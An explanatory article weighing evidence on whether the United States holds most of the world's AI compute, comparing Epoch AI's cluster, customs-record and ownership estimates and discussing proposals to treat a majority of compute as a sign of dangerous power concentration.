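# Whether the United States Already Holds a Majority of World AI Compute

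## AI compute, shares of it, and the majority line

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of it appears to be in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the American share at 75 per cent for the large clusters in its dataset. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 72 per cent for all AI compute acquired since 2022. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes data on AI development, including most of the public numbers on this subject. People disagree about what such figures count, because chips in the United States may belong to foreign companies and American companies may keep chips abroad. They also disagree about what an American majority would mean. One proposal treats control of more than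 half the world's AI compute as a sign of dangerous power, but it is far from obvious that a country controls chips that belong to a dozen rival companies.

### What the chips do

Training or running a modern AI model requires a very large number of multiplications and additions, most of which a machine can do in parallel. AI chips are processors built for that kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

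The number of chips matters in training because a developer can spread one job over thousands of them and finish in weeks what would take a single chip centuries. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of the growth to more chips, 27 per cent to faster chips and 33 per cent to longer training runs.

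After a model is trained, it uses more chip time for every answer it produces, a process called inference. The number of chips limits how many users a company can serve or how many AI agents it can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference for around a billion users. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between serving its customers and developing its next model.

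### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a misleading measure of computing power. Nvidia made about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 but supplied more than 66 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are faster than average. Researchers therefore convert chip counts into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024.

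Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the conversion. Take the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of the H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, which is low for ordinary computing but now common in AI. "Dense" means the rating excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.

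Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's leading domestic chip in 2025, illustrates the conversion to H100e. The H100's rated speed is about 1,979 trillion operations a second. (This can be calculated from the figures that You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, give for an old Google chip, the TPU v3: 123 trillion operations a second, or 0.062 of an H100.) Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is about twice the 16-bit speed of 780 to 800 trillion, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. Dividing by 1,979 trillion gives 0.76 to 0.81 H100e per chip. They estimate that Huawei produced about 600,000 of these chips in 2025, which comes to 455,000 to 485,000 H100e. Their own model, which also allows for uncertainty about the number of chips, gives 460,000.

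The guess about Huawei's 8-bit speed changes the total by only 30,000 H100e, about 0.2 per cent of the world stock of more than 15 million given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The number of chips is harder to estimate because companies rarely disclose it. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper end is roughly twice the lower end.

A chip's rated speed is also theoretical, and its speed on real work depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An error that affects all chips by the same proportion doesn't change a country's share. The share is distorted only if the H100e overstates the performance of one country's chips more than another's. Older figures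 also need some care. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), for example, calculated H100-equivalents from 16-bit speeds. The change in precision usually makes little difference, since most chips double their speed when the precision halves.

A share of AI compute can mean a share of the installed stock (all AI chips in place at a given date) or of the chips sold in a particular quarter or year. The two can diverge quickly because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up about 60 per cent of the stock, and a country that held 70 per cent of the world's compute and bought nothing for a year would end the year with 28 per cent. Epoch approximates the stock by adding up deliveries, without subtracting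 retired chips or waiting for new ones to come online.

### Four relations between a country and a chip

The chip may stand in the country. Adding up all such chips gives the country's location share.

A country's ownership share counts the chips owned by companies based there, wherever the chips are located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* deliberately uses "ownership" loosely, crediting a data centre to the technology company behind it even when outside investors hold a stake. In the same data, "Chinese" means that the owner is a company based in China, whether or not the Chinese state is involved.

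A chip can also be counted as a country's if an organisation there runs its own work on it, whether the organisation owns or rents the chip. A country's share of compute by use can differ greatly from its share by ownership. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of that compute, and Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies owned the rest.

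Finally, the country's law may bind someone with a say over the chip, such as the building's operator, the chip's owner, the customer or the company that designed it. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities consider the nationality of the chip's vendor, along with the chip's territory and owner, in a paper on compute sovereignty that circulates in China as *人工智能计算主权*. The vendor matters for law in particular because US export controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries or buyers, give the United States some influence over chips that American companies have designed and sold but no longer own.

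The answers can differ widely even for a single data centre. In a hypothetical case, an American cloud company owns a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur with 100,000 H100s and rents all of it to a Chinese software firm.

The 100,000 H100e are in Malaysia and have Chinese users, but they count as American-owned because Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company. They do not appear in Epoch's data on China because its figures on users cover five developers, none of them Chinese, and its estimate of smuggled chips covers only hardware that physically enters China.

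Legal authority is split among three countries. Malaysia can regulate the building and its electricity, the United States has authority over the American owner, and China has authority over the Chinese tenant. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The lease was probably lawful under the American export controls in force in April 2026. Epoch AI explains in its work on chip smuggling that those controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to restrictions on the end use and checks against sanctions lists. A change in those rules could end the Chinese firm's access to the compute even if the chips stayed where they are.

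In an equally invented world, there are one million H100e in total, including this data centre. American companies own and use 450,000 of them inside the United States, and everything else apart from the Malaysian site is foreign in every respect. The American share is 45 per cent by location, 55 per cent by ownership and 45 per cent by use, so the United States has a majority only by ownership. Legal reach does not produce a share of this kind, because three governments have legal reach over the same 100,000 chips and the national totals would add up to more than 100 per cent.

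American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), commonly build data centres abroad. The share of world AI compute owned by American companies is therefore larger than the share located in the United States, unless foreign companies own at least as much compute in the United States as American companies own abroad.

### The majority threshold

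The majority threshold is the proposal to treat control of more than half of the world's AI compute as a sign of dangerous power. The danger is that a few people might command so much automated labour that they no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains the worry by looking at large undertakings staffed by people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade all these people that the work is at least acceptable. AI systems that could do the same jobs would remove the need for persuasion, and whoever had the best systems would benefit disproportionately.

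Compute limits how many AI workers an organisation can run, because the number of copies equals the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if an AI system then needs no more computing than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so the workforce would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion people. The assumption about computing needs is a strong one, and Forethought says that its scenarios need AI much more capable than the systems of 2025.

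This relation supplies the most natural reason for drawing the line at half. If everyone's models are equally good and equally efficient, a holder of more than half the compute can run more AI workers than the rest of the world combined. But a developer whose models needed half as much compute per copy could match the rest of the world with only a third of the chips. Forethought expects such gaps to emerge once AI can improve AI, so a dangerous lead might exist well below 50 per cent. Passing the halfway mark also changes nothing in law or engineering, whereas an investor's legal position does change on acquiring most of a company's voting shares.

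Half of world AI compute would still be an extraordinary concentration. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives the fullest definition of the danger. It has three conditions: AI gives "a single actor or small group of actors" enough power to severely disempower most people, they use it to do so, and the resulting order reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Uneven access to hardware is one of several routes to the first condition. A majority of the world's compute would therefore be evidence about how somebody might acquire power, but it would not settle whether the other two conditions are met.

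Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of AI compute. The last figure looks too high, because Epoch AI says only that *most* of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, a group that also includes Meta and sometimes Oracle. Stead and Hobbs use these numbers to illustrate concentration but do not name a level at which it becomes extreme, and the only majority in their definition is a majority of people.

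Forethought and 80,000 Hours do not state the danger as a share of world compute either. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a proposed merger would leave one company with 60 per cent of the compute used to train and run American AI systems. But that is one company's share of one country's compute, and 80,000 Hours does not present it as a general limit. The line at half does not come from any of the three accounts. It is a rule of thumb, and its only support is their reasoning about AI workforces.

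They also leave open who can count as the holder. Stead and Hobbs write that "one country or lab" might build up a lead in AI capabilities, so a country can qualify, but they do not say whether it is a single actor if competing companies hold its compute. 80,000 Hours refers to a few organisations, either companies or governments. Forethought focuses mostly on individuals and small groups inside a country, but adds that a successful coup in the country at the frontier of AI could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world.

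The threshold can mean two things. A national majority exists when more than half of the world's AI compute is located in one country or held by that country's companies taken together. A single-actor majority exists when one decision-maker controls more than half. If ten American companies each held 7 per cent, the United States would have a national majority of 70 per cent, but there would be no single-actor majority unless the companies pooled their compute under one command.

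## The view that most AI compute stands on American soil

Compute share by location is the easiest of these shares to check, because each chip is in only one place at a time. Companies announce their large clusters, customs offices record shipments, and satellites photograph the buildings. Most of the evidence comes from announcements and customs records, and both indicate that well over half of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The figures cited range from 72 to 93 per cent, but they cover different machines at different dates, and the highest is very unlikely to describe the whole world.

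### Counting clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim listed large AI systems and added up their computing power by country. To qualify, a system had to stand on a single campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. This threshold rose as the leading systems became more powerful. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips owned by Elon Musk's xAI, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 similar chips to qualify.

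The team searched Google, automatically and by hand, and went through existing lists. Its most useful sources were company announcements, Epoch AI's records of notable models, and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that operators enter voluntarily. It looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date. The resulting dataset has 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years. The team calculated the national shares from 470 of them.

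In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance and China about 15 per cent, measured by speed in 16-bit arithmetic. On that measure, the American systems together were 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones. The American lead was larger in H100e, with 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The conversion to H100e uses each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, so a chip with no 8-bit mode counts for about half as much as it otherwise would. The totals imply that such chips were much more common in the Chinese clusters.

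The American lead has not been steady. At the start of 2019 the United States had about 70 per cent and China about 20 per cent. China's share grew to about 40 per cent by early 2022 and later fell. The team was unsure whether the rise was real or resulted from gaps in the data.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* acknowledges that the owners of Chinese systems may have become more secretive, but maintains that this has not affected its coverage. In at least one doubtful case, the researchers counted a Chinese machine. Sunway OceanLight was the first system on their list with more than 100,000 chips, but those chips work mainly as general-purpose processors, and few details about the machine are public. It was included because the chips can do 16-bit arithmetic and the machine was among the ten fastest of its time. This example does not suggest that the American majority comes from strictness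 about Chinese entries.

### How far a small sample reaches

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its list covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on data on chip production and companies' chip holdings. The listed systems contain about 10 per cent of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15 per cent of the chips that the largest companies had at the start of 2025. Coverage is better for the largest training runs, with the list including about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known runs.

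Because the list is missing so much, a single machine can shift the national shares. Colossus supplied about a sixth of all the performance on the list, and without it the American share would drop from 75 to 70 per cent.

A more serious worry is that the list omits 80 to 90 per cent of the world's capacity. If the list covers 10 per cent, the United States would need about 47 per cent of the unlisted compute to keep its majority. If it covers 20 per cent, the United States would need about 44 per cent. The list therefore supports a majority only on the assumption that unlisted machines are distributed at least roughly like the listed ones.

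The known gaps give some support to that assumption. The team found about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and few of Google's TPUs, which Google keeps for its own use and rarely discusses. All three companies are American, so these omissions may well make the American share too low. Unannounced clusters in China would make it too high. The researchers trusted their country shares, which they had checked against other data, but they declined to publish shares for single companies or chip types because uneven coverage could easily distort them.

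### One list, many citations

The list stayed public, and other writers soon used it. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted existing and planned AI clusters using Epoch AI's data and its own staff's calculations. The staff caution that the Chinese data include only verified systems and are a lower bound. On its own, this caution is somewhat one-sided, because the American data are a lower bound too. Pilz's team estimated that every country's true capacity was five to ten times what the list showed.

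*The Compute Coalition*, a report by Phillips-Robins et al. for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, refers readers to Epoch AI's page on the same national shares. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* calculates the shares afresh from 482 existing clusters with known locations, giving the United States 77.6 per cent and China 10.8 per cent. These numbers differ slightly from the original ones because the list had changed in the meantime. All these sources still rely on one body of data, so they repeat a single estimate of the American majority.

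The wording changed as the claim was repeated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says that the United States "hosts" 75 per cent of AI supercomputers, meaning that the machines are located there. Visuals for Humans writes that the country "holds" its share of "global" throughput, although the calculation covers only the listed clusters. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), uses 掌握, which can mean to have under one's control. The same report dates the 75 per cent to the end of 2025, nine months after the cluster figure that it appears to repeat, and wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. Some of the imprecision began with the original researchers, whose heading about hosting omits "in our dataset" and whose chart caption refers to countries that "held" a share.

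Saying that the United States "controls 75 per cent" is a different and much stronger claim than saying that 75 per cent is located there, because compute can be located in one country and owned or used from another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that its national shares measure only location. For example, foreign customers pay American hyperscalers to run AI work on machines in the United States, according to Payden & Rygel's *Week Ending* (2026), an investment manager's newsletter. Those machines still count towards the American share by location.

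Another mistake is to count machines that do not exist yet. Epoch AI's list includes planned clusters, which the Federal Reserve's staff charted separately up to 2030. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data-centre company, uses 746 clusters from the list and puts the US total at 39.7 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the entire world's stock in January 2026 at just over 15 million, less than half that figure, so the ranking almost certainly includes planned capacity.

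This mistake can hide the American majority. TRG's ranking gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, almost exactly half of the 79 million that the chart-sharing site Voronoi gives for the top ten countries. But the 79 million cannot describe machines that were running in 2025, so that share is not evidence against an American majority of installed compute. Voronoi also equates its total with 79 exaflops, or 79 billion billion operations a second, which is too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

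A figure of about 70 per cent also appears in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a set of slides from the Japanese bank, but there it is the share of the world's most compute-intensive language models developed in the United States. That share is weak evidence of where the chips were, since a developer in California can rent a cluster in Norway.

### Following the chips through customs

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from trade records instead of announcements. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced it on 27 October 2026 as the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database. The main result, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent has gone to all other countries.

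The method uses a bottleneck in chip production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, as 何 explains. In packaging, a factory joins the processor to its memory and mounts them as a finished component. Most chips then have to cross a border to reach a data centre, and customs offices record them. The method works well for the United States because, according to Payden & Rygel, the country imports almost all of its high-tech equipment.

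In outline, the accounting for each country is simple:

compute acquired = imports − shipments sent on to other countries + domestic production

The last term is zero or close to it for most countries, but not for China, where Huawei and others make chips for the home market that customs records would miss. Epoch AI therefore combines the trade records with data on domestic production.

The result must then be converted from goods into computing power, which makes a large difference. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports on the explorer, puts China's share at 18 per cent of the chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. These figures imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何, who also gives the 18 per cent figure, attributes the gap to export controls and China's reliance on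 weaker chip models.

Trade records have faults too. A shipment may leave the country where it was first recorded, and the exporting and importing countries may record it differently. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

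Such errors alone would erase the American majority only if nearly a third of the compute that Epoch AI places in the United States were actually somewhere else. That would lower the American share from 72 per cent to 50 without changing the world total. The misplaced compute would amount to millions of H100e, in buildings that need a great deal of electricity.

### The rise since 2022

The 72 per cent is an average over four and a half years in which the American share rose. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. 何 also gives 78 per cent for the most recent period.

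These yearly figures are second-hand, but they can be tested against Epoch AI's published total by estimating how much compute was delivered in each period. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held for the whole period, the deliveries would divide up as follows.

| Period | Part of all compute delivered | American share in the period | Contribution to the American total |
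|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 24% | 60–63% | 14–15 points |
| 2025 | 39% | 72% | 28 points |
| First half of 2026 | 37% | 78% | 29 points |
| Whole period | 100% | 71–72% | 71–72 points |

The yearly figures thus reproduce the published 72 per cent. Some could still be wrong, since errors in different years could cancel out, but badly misreported figures would probably have missed the total.

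The table also shows that the result depends heavily on recent purchases. Six months of deliveries in 2026 supplied almost as much compute as all of 2025. If the United States continues to receive 78 per cent of new chips, its cumulative share will move towards 78 per cent within a couple of years, regardless of where chips went in 2022.

### Deliveries and running machines

A customs record shows that a chip arrived in a country, but not whether anyone has switched it on. This total, like Epoch AI's others, therefore includes chips that don't yet have a building or a power connection and chips no longer in use. No one has audited the machines it counts.

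Excluding the chips still waiting to be switched on could lower the American share, because that share is highest among the newest deliveries. If none of the compute delivered anywhere in the first half of 2026 was running yet, the American share of the rest would be 68 per cent on the yearly path above. Even if American operators had switched on none of their deliveries from those six months, while operators elsewhere had switched on all of theirs, the United States would still have about 60 per cent of the compute in operation.

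Removing retired chips would instead raise the average American share slightly, because they come mostly from the early years, when that share was 60 to 63 per cent. The American share stays well above half with either correction.

### Why the two methods differ

The 75 per cent from the cluster list and the 72 per cent from customs records are for dates more than a year apart. If the yearly path and growth rate in the table are right, the customs records imply that the United States had received only about 64 per cent of the compute delivered between the start of 2022 and March 2025, the date of the cluster figure. The two methods therefore differ by about 11 points for the same date.

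Cluster size probably explains much of the difference. Pilz's team left out every system below 1 per cent of the leading machine, whereas customs records also cover chips that go to universities, small cloud companies and corporate server rooms. If American companies build a larger share of the world's biggest clusters than of its smaller ones, a list of big clusters will overstate the American share of all chips. The list will also overstate that share if American companies are more willing than others to announce their clusters.

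The lower figure is therefore the better guide to the whole stock in early 2025. It is still well above half, and the share has risen since.

The second estimate adds less to the first if both could be wrong for the same reason. Epoch AI researchers worked on both, and both rely on the chips' rated speeds, but they use separate records. A company that doesn't announce a new cluster still has to bring the chips through customs, so the trade data largely address the concern that the American majority only reflects which clusters companies publicize. Neither method would catch chips that smugglers hide from customs and whose buyers also stay silent.

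### The 93 per cent figure

Payden & Rygel gave a much higher figure on 24 July 2026, writing that the United States had more than tripled its data-centre capacity in twelve months and was now "home to 93% of global AI compute capacity". The Australian fund company GSFM republished the text as *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*. Neither firm names a source for the figure.

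A 93 per cent US share of all AI compute is incompatible with Epoch AI's customs estimate, which gives China about 10 per cent. On that estimate, the United States could hold at most about 90 per cent, and only if Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and Malaysia had none.

The figure makes much more sense as a share of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI has a separate database of these sites, which is the most likely source of the figure, judging by the subject and timing. Its researchers study satellite images and building permits, estimate how much power each site can supply, and work out how many chips it contains. They count buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and have the same hardware owner or operator.

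This database leaned towards the United States from the start. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it opened with 13 of the largest American sites, and the researchers planned to add the rest of the world later. They also looked for the biggest sites first. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same data, puts the database's coverage in March 2026 at 26 per cent of global capacity, or 5.2 million operational H100e out of the 20.2 million sold through 2025.

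By July, the month of the 93 per cent figure, the database had grown to more than 60 sites in operation or under construction. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that only three of the top 60 were in China. She writes that the sites have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e and cover roughly 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. These figures would imply a world stock of 44 million H100e, more than double what had been sold by the end of 2025, so the 12 million probably includes capacity still under construction.

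If the 93 per cent does describe this set of sites, it is consistent with the customs estimate. American sites in the database would account for about 25 per cent of the world's compute (93 per cent of 27 per cent). For the United States to have 72 per cent overall, about 64 per cent of the compute outside the database would have to be American. That share is plausible for the remaining, smaller sites, and the cluster data also showed a higher American share among large systems than among all chips.

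The biggest sites are American. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the five largest by computing power are Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), followed by Oracle's Stargate Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together they contain about 4.9 million H100e. Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million, more than Pilz's team found in the whole United States in March 2025. In its work on China, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 100,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

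Site counts like this one have an advantage over customs records because they locate buildings and can show whether those buildings are ready to run. They could in principle prove an American majority without any assumption about the compute they miss, but only if the American sites in the database contained more than half of the world's total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at an estimated 44 per cent of world AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026, and the number of sites had reached 99 by late November. At 44 per cent, the database could not prove a majority even if every site in it were American, so the case for a majority of all AI compute still rests mainly on the customs records.

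## The view that American companies own most of it wherever it stands

Customs records show where a chip went but not who owns it. The best reason to count chips by owner instead is that the owner decides what runs on a chip and who may rent it. The American majority is larger on this count. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other American owners bring the total to at least about 79 per cent.

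To reach these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips of each kind the designers have sold, and then divides those chips among the buyers.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and the upgraded H200, is a good example because Nvidia has disclosed more about it than most designers do about their chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing equipment, which came to $102.3 billion in the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this revenue down by chip, so Epoch AI infers the split mostly from the company's commentary on quarterly earnings. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the revenue in 2023 and 2024 to Hopper.

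The next step is to divide by the price:

chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price per chip

Prices are the main difficulty, since journalists and analysts report widely different figures. The researchers settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024, with a central value of about $28,200. Eighty per cent of $102.3 billion is about $82 billion, which would buy 2.9 million chips at the central price, 3.3 million at the lowest and 2.6 million at the highest. The full model, which works quarter by quarter and allows for a little software and cloud revenue, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

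Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, close to the model's estimate of 4.3 million. The model is less accurate for Blackwell, the next generation. Its estimate of 2.5 million is about 15 per cent below Nvidia's own count.

The estimates are less certain for the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many. The researchers use Broadcom's revenue to estimate what Google pays, and they use manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin to estimate the price of a TPU. In January 2026 they revised the margins and their assumptions about which TPU models were in production. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data records that the revisions raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent. Two months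 later the team cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed the number.

### From chips to owners

The second step is to work out who bought the Hoppers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that large cloud companies supply about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated individual companies' purchases, and their combined figures attribute about 53 per cent of the 2024 revenue to those four and Meta. That share of 2.7 million Hoppers is about 1.4 million.

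The five probably bought more than that. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 per cent less for servers than smaller cloud companies, so they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips for their money than the average price implies. Some of Nvidia's revenue also came from weaker chips made for China, which American hyperscalers do not need, so they must have bought a larger share of the full-strength chips than of everything Nvidia sold. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers account for around 60 per cent of the computing power of all Nvidia chips since 2022.

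There is little independent evidence on this split. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which is about 12.5 per cent of the estimated total, compared with the 11 per cent that the analysts' figures imply. Meta never confirmed that it did. Omdia counted only 1.2 million Hoppers for the five companies, but its total for Nvidia was also well below Epoch AI's.

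The split matters most for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. The researchers had no new analyst estimates for most of that year, so they extended the old ones and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital spending. The split is therefore partly extrapolated for a large part of the Nvidia stock. The researchers also report significant uncertainty about most hyperscalers' shares before 2024 and about Oracle's before 2025, but those years account for less of the computing power.

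The researchers count all of Google's and Amazon's own chips as owned by the two companies. Through 2025 Google rented out TPUs but, as far as they could tell, had delivered few or none to outside buyers. They also found no reports of Amazon selling Trainium chips directly.

### How much error the majority can absorb

The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, a share that Epoch AI says has declined over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

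Errors in the number of chips have little effect on the hyperscalers' share, because they change the hyperscalers' holdings and the world total together. Epoch AI estimates that the designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The first release of the sales data, in early January 2026, gave just over 15 million, probably in large part because Nvidia's reported revenue then ran only to October. Undoing the 36 per cent revision to TPUs would remove about 1 million H100e from both Google's holdings and the world total, and the five companies' share would fall only to 69 per cent.

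A mistake in dividing up Nvidia's chips would matter more. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the 20 million H100e, so if the hyperscalers own half of Nvidia's compute instead of 60 per cent, they have 6.7 million H100e from Nvidia. Google's TPUs add almost 4 million and Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 0.9 million. The total is 11.6 million H100e, or 58 per cent of the world's compute, even without the chips that hyperscalers bought from AMD. The five would drop below half only if they owned less than about 38 per cent of Nvidia's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statements, since the lowest share it gave between mid-2024 and January 2026 was 45 per cent, and that figure apparently excluded Meta.

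The 71 per cent figure may also be too low. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data describes a correction on 15 April 2026, the day after the figure was published. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. If the 71 per cent was calculated from the uncorrected total, the right figure is nearer 75.

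### Adding the other American owners

Several American companies besides the hyperscalers own large numbers of AI chips. The largest is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. The estimate of its chip count is one of the firmer ones, because CoreWeave has published its power capacity for every quarter of 2025 and its chip count for earlier years. The estimated number of chips implies 2025 revenue of about $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

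The following table uses a world total of 20 million H100e and assumes the 71 per cent figure is correct. Tesla's figure is the company's own, for September 2025, and the others are Epoch AI estimates for the end of that year.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.3% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 2.8% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 0.6% |
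| **These American companies together** | **15.7 million** | **79%** |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| All other owners | about 3.2 million | about 16% |

A precise American total isn't possible because nobody has a full breakdown of the last row. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Some of these owners are clearly American. The data also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, although Epoch AI notes that those two companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon.

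Part of the last row is just as clearly foreign. Nvidia markets projects that build up computing outside the United States, usually with government support, as "sovereign AI". These projects made up 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and most of the customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If that share applied to all the Nvidia chips in the stock, the projects would hold about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. The row also includes chips smuggled to China, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, or about 3 per cent of the world total. Together the two would make up about 13 of the row's 16 per cent, leaving about 3 per cent that could be American. On these figures, American companies owned roughly 79 to 82 per cent of the world's AI compute.

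Because the data define ownership loosely, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against using them to work out a company's financial assets. If some investors in American data centres are foreign, the American share of the assets is smaller than the table suggests. Foreign stakes matter less for control if the investors have no say in what runs on the chips.

### Ownership after 2025

Epoch AI's published ownership shares stop at the end of 2025 because the researchers did not consider the next quarter's data final. Nvidia's statements suggest that the hyperscalers accounted for a smaller share of its sales by then. Earlier in 2025, the four large cloud companies, not counting Meta, supplied about half of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, those four and Meta together supplied only slightly more than half, and other customers led the growth.

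Google's chips have the opposite effect. Shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. But Google won't own all of them. The AI developer Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, and the researchers expected it to own 10 to 20 per cent of the year's production if forecasts held. TPUs that go to Anthropic lower the hyperscalers' share but don't change the American total.

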